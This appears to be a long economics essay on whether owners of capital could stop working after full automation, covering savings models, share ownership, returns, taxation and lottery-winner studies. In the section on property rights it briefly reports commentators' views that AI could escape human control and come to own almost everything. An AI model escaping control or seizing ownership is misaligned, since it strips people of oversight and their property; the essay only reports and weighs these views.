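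The historical record also suggests that endless wants slow the growth of leisure but don't stop it. Boppart and Krusell (2016) report in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* that hours of work in the United States and other countries have fallen by a little under half a percent a year, a rate that halves them in about 150 years. Keynes expected a much faster decline, but people still took part of their gains as free time, even as advertisers, inventors and neighbours gave them new things to want.

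Becker and Rayo's best-known criticism of Keynes supports the opposing view, that wealthy people would stop striving, once machines do the work. They note that the English gentlemen Keynes watched held their wealth as land and financial assets. This wealth let them afford more leisure without raising the pay they gave up by not working. In today's rich countries most wealth consists of skills, which pay only when their owner uses them, so a rich surgeon gives up a lot of money whenever she takes a day off. Freeman likewise explains the long hours of the American rich largely by the size of the rewards for extra effort. If full automation made skills nearly worthless, owners of capital would be in the gentlemen's position, and these explanations for long hours would no longer apply to them.

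### Wealth that nobody means to spend

Some people may want a fortune without wanting anything it buys. In *'The spirit of capitalism' and long-run growth*, Zou finds versions of this idea in Adam Smith, Karl Marx, Weber and Keynes. Economists express it by putting wealth in the utility function, which assumes that people value holding wealth as well as what it will buy.

Let *u*(*c*) be the satisfaction an owner gets from spending *c* in a year, and *v*(*W*) the satisfaction she gets from having wealth *W*. A number β, slightly below 1, is the weight she puts on next year's satisfaction compared with this year's. She chooses her spending to maximise

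*u*(*c*(0)) + *v*(*W*(0)) + β[*u*(*c*(1)) + *v*(*W*(1))] + β²[*u*(*c*(2)) + *v*(*W*(2))] + …

and her wealth changes from year to year according to

*W*(*t* + 1) = (1 + *r*)*W*(*t*) − *c*(*t*)

Now let her spend one dollar less in year *t*. This costs her *u*′(*c*(*t*)), the satisfaction from the last dollar she would have spent. She enters the next year with one more dollar of wealth, which she enjoys owning, and that is worth β*v*′(*W*(*t* + 1)) to her today. During that year the dollar grows to 1 + *r* dollars. If she spends all of it, her wealth in every later year is unchanged, and she gains a further β(1 + *r*)*u*′(*c*(*t* + 1)). When she is already making the best choice, this small change can neither help nor hurt her, so the cost equals the two gains:

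*u*′(*c*(*t*)) = β[(1 + *r*)*u*′(*c*(*t* + 1)) + *v*′(*W*(*t* + 1))]

For someone who cares only about consumption, the last term is zero and a saved dollar is just delayed spending. If she also values wealth itself, the saved dollar gives her pleasure until she spends it. She therefore cuts this year's spending until the last dollar she spends is worth as much to her as the last dollar she saves. She faces the same choice every year, so she may never spend her savings. Shi, Wang and Zou (2024) show in *The spirit of capitalism, innovation and long-run growth* that, in a continuous-time version, the extra term has exactly the same effect as greater patience.

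If both kinds of satisfaction are logarithmic, with *v*(*W*) = γ ln *W*, the solution is to spend the same fraction of wealth each year:

*c*/*W* = (1 − β)(1 + *r*)/(1 + βγ)

Suppose an owner has $10 million, a return of 15%, and a β of about 0.974. If γ is zero, meaning she has no love of wealth, she spends 3% of her wealth, or $300,000 in the first year, and has about $300 million after 30 years. If γ is 1, she spends $152,000 in the first year and has about $444 million after 30 years. Her annual spending would take about 52 years to catch up with what it would have been with a γ of zero.

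In this version rich and poor save the same proportion of their wealth. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, wanted to explain why the rich save a larger one, and he did it by making wealth a luxury. A person divides a lifetime sum between the amount she spends, *c*, and the amount she keeps, *k*. In his worked example the last dollar spent is worth 1/*c*² to her and the last dollar kept is worth 1/(*k* + 1). The value of spending fades faster than the value of keeping. Someone with little spends everything, while a richer person divides the money so that *c*² = *k* + 1. With sums in millions of dollars, the example works out like this:

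| Lifetime wealth | Spends | Keeps | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | 0% |
| $5 million | $2 million | $3 million | 60% |
| $19 million | $4 million | $15 million | 79% |
| $109 million | $10 million | $99 million | 91% |
| $10.1 billion | $100 million | $10.0 billion | 99% |

Carroll noted that it is physically difficult to spend a very large fortune on things that do not last. Bill Gates was worth about $40 billion at the time. At a 10% return, he would have had to spend more than $10 million a day to stop getting richer, and buying houses and paintings would not have counted, because they are assets too.

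People who saved only for their own later spending would run down their wealth in old age and buy annuities, which pay an income until death and leave nothing behind. Carroll checked both predictions using American surveys from 1983 to 1995. Among households over 65, annuities and similar assets, including the family home, made up about 55% of wealth on average, but only 10% for the richest 1%. Wealth in the top percentile also did not noticeably decline after age 65.

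Carroll found little sign in what rich people said that they save for their children, which is the obvious alternative explanation. Only 2% of the richest 1% named leaving an inheritance as their main reason for saving, and 4% put it among their top five. In a three-hour focus group about saving, eight wealthy people never mentioned bequests. Among the wealthy elderly, 23% of those with children had spent more than their income in the past year, compared with none of the childless, although there were very few childless households.

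Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2000), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, agree that people with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of their income, but think that bequests and precautions against bad luck can explain this. People may also be poor judges of their own motives, or prefer not to discuss inheritance with strangers. In support of Carroll's view, Francis (2007), in *Wealth and the Capitalist Spirit*, added a taste for wealth to an otherwise standard model of saving and obtained a concentration of wealth like that of the United States, though other assumptions might produce the same result. Kaplow (2009), in *Utility from Accumulation*, reports that a taste for wealth also helps explain how people choose between giving during their lives and leaving bequests.

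A businesswoman might treat her fortune as a score, use it to outrank her friends, want the power it brings or plan to endow a university. In each case she would behave as if she valued wealth for itself, so Carroll does not claim that the rich are misers. Researchers cannot distinguish these motives from data on saving. They might be able to under full automation, because the motives would give people different reasons to keep striving.

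### Why a love of wealth need not mean work

The equation for saving does not include hours of work. Shi and colleagues, for example, assume a fixed labour force that is always fully employed. Wang and Zou (2025), in *Romer Meets Weber-Schumpeter*, attribute more than half of long-run American growth to the capitalist spirit, but the effect in their model comes from faster saving and from moving skilled people into research. Their result is therefore not evidence that the rich love to work.

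An owner who loves wealth has a reason to work only if working makes her noticeably wealthier. With $10 million at a 15% return, she receives $1.5 million a year. A full-time job at $17 an hour pays about $34,000 a year, which her capital earns in about eight days. She could add the same amount to her fortune without working by spending $34,000 less a year.

Running her own investments is a better prospect. If her judgement raises the return by one percentage point, she gains $100,000 a year on a fortune of $10 million and $100 million a year on $10 billion. This could explain why some very rich people work so hard. It also fits the argument in *The Spirit of Capitalism, Entrepreneurship, and Talent Allocation* (Ming and Zou, 2024) that a strong taste for wealth draws people into entrepreneurship. In the paper's model, some of those people are rich but not very good entrepreneurs.

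Once software manages money and companies better than a wealthy person does, her desire for more wealth becomes a reason to resign, and the stronger that desire, the sooner she should do so. If the software would earn 15% a year and she would earn 14%, running a $10 billion fortune herself costs her $100 million a year.

### If machines do the work better than the owner

The motives that looked alike in Carroll's data would then lead to quite different lives.

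| What the owner wants | What she would probably do |
| --- | --- |
| To fulfil a duty to work | Keep working if the duty is to be diligent; stop, or look for people who need her, if the duty is to be useful |
| To win | Compete where the rules keep machines out |
| To create | Carry on if she enjoys the making; lose interest if she needs to have made the best version |
| Company and structure | Work, or join anything else that provides them |
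| Positional goods | Save and invest, since pay no longer buys them |
| Wealth itself | Save, and leave the management to machines |
| A private kingdom | Keep control of the firm and delegate the work |
| Other people's esteem | Whatever her society admires |

The desire to win can survive automation. People still play chess decades after computers surpassed them, because they want to beat other people. But business would be a poorer test of ability if every owner had access to equally good AI managers. The largest fortunes would go to whoever started with the most, saved the most or got lucky, so an entrepreneur who wanted to prove her ability might prefer to compete at something like chess.

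Esteem is the hardest motive to predict, because its two traditional signals, busyness and leisure, both depend on scarcity. Busyness impresses Americans because it suggests that other people need a person's skills, and full automation would leave few skills that anyone needed. A busy pianist would still impress if audiences still wanted human performers, but a busy accountant might seem eccentric. Leisure would also be a weak signal if everyone had plenty of it. Veblen's gentlemen earned esteem by spending their free time on accomplishments that took years to learn. Rich people might do the same and work extremely hard at things that nobody would pay for.

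Power gives an owner the strongest reason to stay involved, and exercising it may take very little of her time. A founder who keeps most of the votes can decide what her company builds, whom it supplies and which causes it pays for, while machines do everything else. Some founders would enjoy this power less with fewer employees to command, while others would find the company easier to run. If she sold her shares and bought an index fund, her income might be just as high, but she would lose control of the company.

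## Whether the returns would last and reach today's owners

Someone with $500,000 could stop work at once if the money earned 15% a year, but most people own far less than that in shares or other business assets. Those who own that much could still lose the income if returns fell, asset prices collapsed, or governments stopped protecting their property.

### Who owns the capital

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42% held no shares in 2022. Shares matter most here because they are claims on the firms that would own the robots. They are also much more concentrated than wealth in general. The richest 1% of American households held 31.7% of all wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). They own about 54% of publicly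 traded shares.

The table roughly estimates what this means for each person by dividing American households' shares among 270 million adults, using Trammell and Patel's figures for who owns them. Bloomberg Government's figures imply that households own about $174 trillion in total, and Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) puts a record 33% of household wealth in shares at the end of 2025.

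| Group, by wealth | Portion of all public shares | Shares per adult | Yearly income at a 15% return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richest 1% | 54% | $11.5 million | $1.7 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $920,000 | $138,000 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $32,000 | $4,800 |
| Poorer half | 1% | $4,200 | $640 |

On these figures, a 15% return would let many of the richest tenth stop working, but hardly anyone else. Barnett and colleagues expected even a small amount of capital to pay for a comfortable retirement. The average adult in the third row has $32,000 and would need an annual return of over 100% to retire on $50,000 a year.

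People in the poorer half do own other things, but about half of their wealth is real estate, usually the home they live in. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost the worst asset to own during a leap in automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. Nor is it a luxury that very rich people would compete to buy. The land under it may one day be valuable, but land is a small part of the price of most houses. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. (A house does still save its owner the rent, so she needs less income to stop working.)

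Trammell and Patel summarise the effect with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held their wealth in the same index fund, incomes would be as unequal as wealth is now. Since the poor hold houses and the rich hold shares, the Gini coefficient for incomes would probably be higher than 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

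### Better returns for larger investors

Rich investors may also earn more on each dollar. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. Trammell and Patel attribute this partly to the fixed cost of finding and checking good investments, which is trivial for a $10 billion fund but prohibitive for someone with $10,000.

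Trammell and Patel are more concerned about private firms, whose shares the public cannot buy. Much economic growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly, largely by taking customers from older ones. These firms are usually private at that stage, so the gains go to founders, early employees and a few large investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute most of the rise to the growing importance of secret technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can pay experts to examine such a firm, but a small one has to guess and so offers less for the shares. They add that if a handful of people owned nearly everything, firms would have little reason to sell shares to anyone else.

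Small investors have some indirect access to private companies, because listed companies can own stakes in them. AI might also make it cheaper to value secretive firms and to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel do not know which tendency will be stronger, but they doubt that the gap in returns will disappear.

A modest gap between her return and the average would not stop the woman with $500,000 from retiring on $50,000 a year. If the average return were 15% and she earned 11%, she would still receive $55,000. At 9% she would receive $45,000 and have to draw on her capital, which would run out in the 27th year. A gap would reduce her share of total wealth much more easily. In the earlier example all wealth grows by 12% a year, so on an 11% return her share would shrink even if she spent nothing.

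*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents largely wrote from Chen's outline, models ordinary households that fear losing their pay to AI and cannot buy the private firms that would profit. They buy listed AI shares as partial insurance, which drives up the price. When the model assumes a 1% chance each period of a sudden leap in AI, these shares cost roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. In the paper's main example, the leap raises total consumption by half, but the typical household consumes a quarter less than before because its share of the total halves.

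### Land, energy and machines that go out of date

In the growth model where machines make more machines, the return on capital never falls. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) argues that this is an extreme assumption. In its supply-and-demand analysis, firms pay less for an extra machine as machines become abundant, because land or energy runs short or because customers care little about the trillionth computer chip. Savers add to the stock of machines only while the return is high enough to reward them for waiting, and Albrecht puts the minimum they need at 3% to 5% a year after depreciation. Once the return falls to that level, people consume the income and the stock stops growing.

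How soon this would happen depends on how much production relies on the scarce input. Suppose output is proportional to

*K*^(1 − λ) × *T*^λ

where *K* is machines, *T* is a fixed amount of land and other natural resources, and λ is the share of income that goes to the owners of those resources. What a machine earns before wear is then proportional to *K*^(−λ). Start with the earlier figures, in which a dollar of machines earns 20 cents a year and loses 5 to wear. For the return after wear to fall from 15% to 4%, earnings before wear must fall from 20 cents to 9, so the stock of machines has to grow by a factor of

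(20/9)^(1/λ)

If λ is 20%, the stock of machines would have to grow 54-fold. That would take 35 years at the full 12% a year, and longer once growth slowed as the return fell. Trammell and Patel put the share of natural resources at about 5% of world income and see few signs of an increase. With λ at 5%, the stock of machines would have to grow more than eight-million-fold, which would take 141 years at 12%. They expect the share to approach 100% eventually, if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. The formula leaves out this possibility because it holds λ constant. A shortage of energy or of some rare metal could come much sooner.

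Even a temporary boom could be enough for someone with modest capital. Suppose the woman with $500,000 spends $50,000 a year and earns 15% during the boom and 4% afterward. If the boom lasts 13 years, she will have about $1.36 million, which will then earn $54,000 a year indefinitely. If it lasts only ten, she will have about $1 million and can keep spending $50,000 a year for another 41 years. People who start with little, or who start late, would be in the same position as savers today.

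Landowners could gain the income that machine owners lose. Their share of total income grows as machines become abundant and land does not, unless λ really is constant. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) say in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that land and commodity prices could soar if AI can replace labour but not natural resources. Someone who owns both land and machines is therefore less exposed to the loss Albrecht describes than someone who owns only machines.

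Albrecht also objects that machines become obsolete. A computer chip may wear out by only 5% a year, but a better chip next year can reduce its value by another 20% to 30%. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers require a 3% return, each dollar of machines has to earn at least 33 cents a year, however many machines already exist. In the earlier growth model, a dollar of machines earned 20 cents a year if the machinery to replace one worker cost about $270,000, and 65 cents if it cost $50,000. With 30% depreciation, nobody would build the $270,000 machinery, but the $50,000 machinery would still return 35% a year after depreciation.

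Chips go out of date because new ones do more for the same money, so the progress that hurts owners of old machines also raises the return on new investment. Albrecht recognises both effects. He concludes that returns could stay high for a while and capital's share of income could reach 70% or 80%, but that nobody should assume the process will continue without limit. That seems right, and people who already own a lot could still have a long and comfortable retirement.

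### Paying for people

Machines might produce nearly everything and their owners might still receive only a small part of total income. Philip Trammell shows how in his essay for Forethought on human-intrinsic goods, such as live concerts. He imagines that each person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Here *K* is the amount of machine-made goods she has, *L* is the amount of human-intrinsic goods, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction and human performances at most 1, so she does not care very much about the human touch. Prices depend on what the last unit of each good is worth to her, which is 10e^(−*K*) for machine-made goods and e^(−*L*) for human ones. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives the labour share:

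*L*e^(−*L*) / (*L*e^(−*L*) + 10*K*e^(−*K*))

Now keep *L* at 1, because the number of people is limited, and let the machines multiply.

| Machine-made goods per person (*K*) | Labour share | Machine-made goods that one unit of human work buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 810 |

In Trammell's own example, *K* is 5 and workers receive about half of all income. When *K* is 10, people have so many machine-made things that another one is almost worthless to them, and they spend nearly all their money on each other's work.

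This would not make an owner poor in the ordinary sense. Someone with an average amount of capital and no job would still have ten units of machine-made goods, enough to give her almost all the satisfaction such goods can provide. But her capital income would buy only about 1% of one person's work. She could stop working, though work such as singing would pay her far more than her capital does.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson believes something like this will happen. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that people will keep wanting human lovers, artists and podcasters, and that nobody will impress a partner with a robot's perfect gift. He also predicts that good AI art will make human art more valuable. Thompson makes podcasts himself and admits that his optimism may be self-interested.

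Trammell thinks the labour share will fall anyway, mainly because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that singers would one day earn all the income, since people want only so many horses, yurts and cheese. People now spend their money on cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Many people still like Coca-Cola's original drink, but its share of the American soda market has fallen from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other companies kept developing new sodas. AI could invent new products much faster than people have.

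He also points out that human company takes time. Let *L* now be the fraction of her time that a person spends on human performances, and let *N* measure the quality of what machines offer. Her satisfaction is

*N*(1 − *L*)(1 − e^(−*K*)) + *L*

If *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) is greater than 1, every minute with a human performer makes her worse off, even if the performance is free. Most people already spend far more on films than on theatre, and Trammell expects machine-made entertainment to improve much more than theatre.

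Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts. Some people also never run out of uses for machines. A rich philanthropist may always want to help more people, and a rich 90-year-old may pay almost anything for another decade. Trammell notes that the American arts, entertainment and recreation sector is 1.1% of the economy, slightly smaller than mining, and that its wages come to less than 0.6%. According to Hubmer (2023), which he cites, richer Americans spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, yet labour's share of income fell as the country got richer because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

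The historical argument is persuasive about averages but allows for exceptions. People pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, and Trammell accepts that a few top entertainers might keep earning enormous sums. That would make little difference to an owner who only wants to cover her living expenses.

### A higher return and a lower price

A rise in the return on capital could leave an owner worse off at first. A share is worth whatever investors will pay today for its future dividends, and they will pay less if they can earn a higher return elsewhere. Chow and colleagues give the simplest version in an appendix to an earlier essay, where the price is *D*/*r*, with *D* a constant yearly profit and *r* the return investors require. If profits double but *r* triples, the price falls by a third.

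When dividends grow at a rate *g*, the price becomes

*P* = *D*/(*r* − *g*)

The earlier comparison was between an economy that needs labour, with a return of 4% and growth of 2%, and a fully automated one, with a return of 15% and growth of 12%. The price of a share is 50 times its dividend in the first economy and 33 times in the second. If investors learned overnight that the second economy was about to begin, share prices would drop by a third unless dividends jumped immediately. The woman's $500,000 would become $333,000. At 15%, that would return $50,000 a year, just enough for her to retire.

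Whether share prices would fall depends on how people react to the prospect of being rich. If they strongly prefer steady spending, they will want to spend some of the wealth they expect next decade now, and interest rates will have to rise a lot before anyone is willing to save. Economists measure this preference with the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which is low when people are reluctant to shift spending from one year to another. In the standard model, faster growth lowers share prices when the elasticity is below one and raises them when it is above one. Chow and colleagues mention one estimate of 0.1, which would mean a steep fall, but financial economists often assume a figure above one.

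Owners of other assets could lose much more. Suppose a house or a very long inflation-linked bond is worth $500,000 because it brings in $20,000 a year, a return of 4%. If investors can get 15% elsewhere and the $20,000 never grows, the asset's price falls to about $133,000. A homeowner who planned to sell and live on the proceeds would have to keep working, although she would still have somewhere to live. Someone with $500,000 in a bank account that paid the market rate would lose nothing and could earn $75,000 a year.

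Investors show little sign of expecting returns like this soon. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin said that the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75% in March 2026. This was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below what he would expect if markets foresaw growth of 30% a year.

News about AI has had the opposite effect. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 dates when leading companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 of the dates, when forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their estimated arrival date for general AI earlier. Investors may have become more pessimistic about their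 own future consumption. Another possible explanation is that AI enriches people who save most of what they get, and their savings push interest rates down.

Caballero (2026) models this second mechanism in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*. In his model, AI shifts income towards owners who save a lot, and their saving gradually lowers the interest rate. If he is right, the saving that makes fortunes grow would also reduce what each dollar earns, and a modest owner would need a larger sum to retire on. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is correct.

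### Whether the law would still protect owners

All these calculations assume that today's shareholders will still own their shares after full automation. Thompson finds this implausible. He thinks it odd to imagine that AI could do everything yet remain under human control and the property laws of 2025, and he considers an AI that escapes human control more realistic. If abundance does arrive peacefully, he expects people's ideas about property to change a great deal. He also asks why anyone would need to own robots if robots already supplied everything they wanted.

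The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists what has to be true for Trammell and Patel's wealthy families to keep their fortunes. Humans have to survive, stay in charge of their investments although AI systems far outthink them, and remain the main owners of capital. Courts have to respect private claims of any size, up to whole galaxies. He doubts nearly all of this. If the law let AI systems own property, he thinks they would earn the best returns and end up owning almost everything. If the law did not, he thinks they would find it very hard to do business.

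Shareholders depend on governments to enforce their ownership, and governments have confiscated property in much smaller upheavals. Chow and colleagues think a government might well try to nationalise a company that developed such powerful AI. Nobody can reliably estimate these risks, and an owner can do little about them. Diversification protects her if one company or country takes her assets, but not if governments generally stop enforcing property rights.

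Taxation is a milder threat, and it might benefit many owners. Trammell and Patel argue that a democracy could redistribute more easily after full automation, because it would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. They favour a steep tax on large holdings of capital. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if voters stay in control, and he thinks a very small tax could support everyone in great comfort.

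Take a simple version, in which the government collects half of all capital income and divides it equally among adults. American household wealth of $174 trillion comes to about $640,000 per adult. At a 15% return, half of the income on that is roughly $48,000 each. The woman with $500,000 would pay $37,500 and receive $48,000, so she would be better off, because her wealth is below the average. A person with no capital would also receive $48,000 and could stop working too. Someone with $10 billion would pay $750 million a year and get the same $48,000 back. (This counts all household wealth as capital that earns 15%, which is too generous to houses.)

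Albrecht points out that if the tax lowers their return, savers can respond by saving less, so some machines are never built. In the earlier growth model, cutting the after-tax return from 15% to 7.5% would slow growth from 12% a year to about 4.5%. He adds that while the economy still needs workers, fewer machines also mean lower wages, so workers end up paying for much of a tax on capital. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth. They mention that in this kind of economy a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared out equally, would avoid the problem, but it would not stop wealth from becoming more concentrated.

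Owners might also move their investments abroad. Trammell and Patel observe that an investor can do this without shipping any machines, by putting all new investment in a country with lower taxes. If she starts with equal amounts in two countries and reinvests all her returns in the low-tax one, she will have twice as much there as in the other after about eight years at a return of 5%, or about three years at 15%. Factories that need no workers could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or outer space. Trammell and Patel therefore think a high tax would require international agreement, which they consider very hard to get.

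Rapid growth makes redistribution cheaper, though. Once the American economy is ten times its 2024 size, paying every adult $50,000 a year would take about 5% of output. Chen argues that even very wasteful transfers would work after such growth. If half the money were lost on the way, the cost would still be only about 10% of output. It is harder to know whether anyone would be willing to pay. Mowshowitz regards such payments as charity, since people without capital would have no economic or military power to demand them. Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep some influence because even a few of them could do great damage, but this looks like an unreliable basis for a regular income.

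### Modest incomes and great fortunes

To spend $50,000 a year forever on $500,000, a person needs a return of 10% after tax. Strong demand for human work would not by itself push her return below that, at least measured in the machine-made goods she needs to live on. If large investors earned better returns than small ones, hers would fall below 10% only if the gap exceeded five percentage points. Shortages of land and energy would be a danger if they came within about the first 13 years, before she had saved enough to live on 4%.

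The owner of $10 billion would receive $400 million a year even at a 4% return, so none of these things could force her back to work. They would affect how fast her fortune grew and how much of other people's time it could buy. Steep taxes on large holdings would reduce her fortune directly but would probably help someone with $500,000.

A fall in asset prices is more serious for the smaller owner, because a loss of one-third would use up her margin and a larger loss would keep her at work. A collapse of property rights would ruin both owners, and neither could go back to earning a living if machines did every job. The risk of such a collapse is the best reason to doubt that owners could safely stop working, and it is also the one on which economics offers the least guidance.

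## What lottery winners and heirs do

An owner whose returns are large and safe enough to live on still has to decide whether to work. People who are already rich are a poor guide to her decision because they differ from everyone else in more than their wealth. A surgeon with $5 million may work long hours because each hour pays so well, and she may have the $5 million because she has always liked working long hours. Comparing her with a poorer neighbour who works less therefore reveals very little about how money affects a person's hours.

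Lottery prizes are a much better test. Chance decides who wins, and winning doesn't change the wage a player's employer offers or how much she likes her job. If winners' earnings then fall by more than those of similar players, the prize is almost certainly the reason. In the model of hours, *y* goes up while *w* and *b* stay the same, so lottery studies measure the income effect on its own. Inheritances come close to this, although most heirs expect them. Owners who sell a firm also receive a large sum, but they choose when to sell. *Income and Tax Consequences of Selling Ownership Stakes* (Moon and Wu, 2026) points out that some may sell because they already want to work less.

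### American lottery winners

*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) uses tax records from 1999 to 2016 to track the pay of 90,731 Americans before and after they won at least $30,000 in a state lottery. The winners, aged 21 to 64, were fairly ordinary. They were 44 years old on average, 79% had a job, and their average pay was $34,541, compared with $33,005 for all working-age tax filers. They were somewhat more likely than filers overall to be single and male.

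The researchers compared each year's winners with people who would win in a later year. Both groups played the lottery, so their earnings should have moved in parallel until the first group won, and they did. After winning, people earned about $3,800, or 11%, less per year than they otherwise would have, and their earnings were still down five years later. The result barely changed when the researchers instead compared winners with people who never won during the period.

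For each $100 a household won after tax, it earned about $2.30 less in each of the next five years. The drop was $3.10 for households in the top quarter of incomes and $1.30 for those in the bottom quarter. But poorer winners were more likely to stop working altogether, while richer winners more often kept a job and earned less from it. About half of the total fall in winners' wages came from people who stopped working.

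A fall of $2.30 sounds small next to $100, but the $100 arrives once and the fall repeats every year. To compare them, Golosov and colleagues worked out how much a winner could spend each year if she spread the prize evenly over the rest of her life. If *L* is the prize, *r* the return she earns on it and *n* the number of years she has left, counting this one, the yearly amount is

*rL* / [(1 + *r*)(1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))]

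The estimates assume a 2.5% return and death at 80. A 44-year-old who won $100,000 could then spend about $4,070 a year. If her household's earnings fell by the average of $2,340, it would lose 57 cents of pay for each extra dollar of yearly unearned income. The figure across winners of all ages is 52 cents, so the marginal propensity to earn is about minus 0.5.

| Household income before the win | Less earned per year for each $100 won | Fall in the winner's chance of having a job, for each $100,000 won | Change in yearly earnings for each extra $1 of yearly unearned income |
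| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | $1.33 | 5.2 points | −$0.31 |
| Second quarter | $2.27 | 4.4 points | −$0.52 |
| Third quarter | $2.65 | 3.5 points | −$0.59 |
| Highest quarter | $3.13 | 2.3 points | −$0.67 |
| Everyone | $2.34 | 3.7 points | −$0.52 |

Households also spent 58 cents more for each extra dollar. The 58 cents and the 52 cents of lost pay add up to more than a dollar because people who earn less pay less tax, about 11 cents less here.

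These results would be misleading if winners typically spent all the money within a year or two. To check, the researchers used the interest and dividends on winners' tax returns to estimate how much of their wealth they used each year. They estimated that winners used an average of $8,265 more a year, close to the $7,497 that the formula predicts. The typical winner apparently saved most of the prize and drew on it slowly while continuing to work.

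In the logarithmic model of hours, a marginal propensity to earn of −0.52 implies a *b* of about 1.1, so the engineer, with a *b* of 1, is close to the average American lottery winner. The model fits less well across income levels, because it predicts the same response at all of them unless richer people value free time more.

Money also changed which jobs people took. Among winners who stayed employed, an extra $10,000 a year of unearned income raised the chance of working for a lower-paying employer than before by about two percentage points, and lowered the chance of working for a higher-paying one by about the same amount. Golosov and colleagues think these winners were giving up pay for more pleasant work. This fits Phelps's argument that wealth leads people to choose more interesting jobs. Older winners were more likely to stop working for good. For those aged 62 to 64, each $100,000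 raised the chance of being out of work for at least two years in a row by about five percentage points, from a baseline of 40%.

### A smaller response in Sweden

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) reports an even cleaner experiment using three Swedish lotteries: a savings account that paid prizes instead of interest, a monthly subscription lottery that raises money for the Social Democratic Party, and a scratch card whose luckiest buyers drew their prizes on breakfast television. The researchers knew the rules of each draw well enough to compare players who had exactly the same chance of winning a given prize. Golosov and colleagues could not do this because American tax records don't show who entered which draw.

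A prize of 1 million kronor, or about $140,000, lowered the winner's earnings before tax by a total of roughly 80,000 kronor over the next ten years. That is about half of one year's average income. Most of the fall came from shorter hours, and winners were no more likely than other players to change employer or occupation. Over a lifetime, the estimated fall in earnings is about 11% of the windfall, which is a marginal propensity to earn of about minus 0.1. The estimate in the version of the study published in 2017 was minus 0.14.

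Some scratch-card winners received monthly payments instead of a lump sum, which made their prize somewhat like capital income. The payments ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 kronor (about $1,400 to $7,000) and lasted between 10 and 50 years. The largest were three and a half times the median Swede's disposable income. According to Golosov and colleagues, the Swedish researchers found that people responded to monthly payments in much the same way as to lump sums.

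The American and Swedish headline figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, although the American one is almost four times as large. Golosov and colleagues recalculated both on the same basis.

| What the estimate counts | United States | Sweden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household's earnings before tax | −0.52 | −0.33 |
| Winner's own earnings before tax | −0.43 | −0.27 |
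| The same, but with a return of 1.5% on the prize instead of 2.5% | −0.49 | −0.28 |
| Winner's own pay after tax, with a return of 1.5% | −0.41 | −0.14 |

The first row includes winners' spouses, who also work less after a win, though the drop is smaller than the winner's. The biggest change comes in the last row. Sweden taxes earnings steeply, so a Swede who gives up 28 cents of pay loses only 14 cents of spending money. Pay before tax is the better measure for predicting how much people would work, because it falls in proportion to hours if the wage stays the same. On that measure, Swedish winners respond a bit more than half as strongly as American winners, and Dutch winners are close to the Swedes.

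Taxes cannot easily explain the rest of the gap. In the logarithmic model, higher taxes on earnings reduce the take-home pay lost by working an hour less, so a given prize should lead Swedes to give up more pre-tax pay than Americans do. One possible explanation is that Swedes valued extra free time less because they already had longer holidays, but the lottery data can't confirm this.

The American and Swedish estimates predict different choices for the engineer, who could earn $300,000 by working every waking hour. With the *b* of about 1.1 that fits American households, she would stop working once her capital income reached roughly $274,000. The like-for-like Swedish estimate of −0.33 implies a *b* of 0.5, so she would not stop until it reached $600,000. At a 15% return, her $2 million would bring in $300,000 a year, so she would retire if she resembled the average American winner but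 keep working part of the time if she resembled the average Swedish winner.

### Extending the line to $3 million

If a household earns $70,000 a year and gives up $2.34 of yearly pay for each $100 it wins, it would stop working completely at a prize of about $3 million ($70,000 divided by 0.0234), though this estimate is not very reliable.

Very few of the American winners got close to $3 million. The median gain after tax was about $44,000 per adult, enough to spend an extra $1,900 a year, and about a tenth gained more than $200,000. The calculation therefore assumes that people who win 70 times the median would respond to each dollar as the typical winner did.

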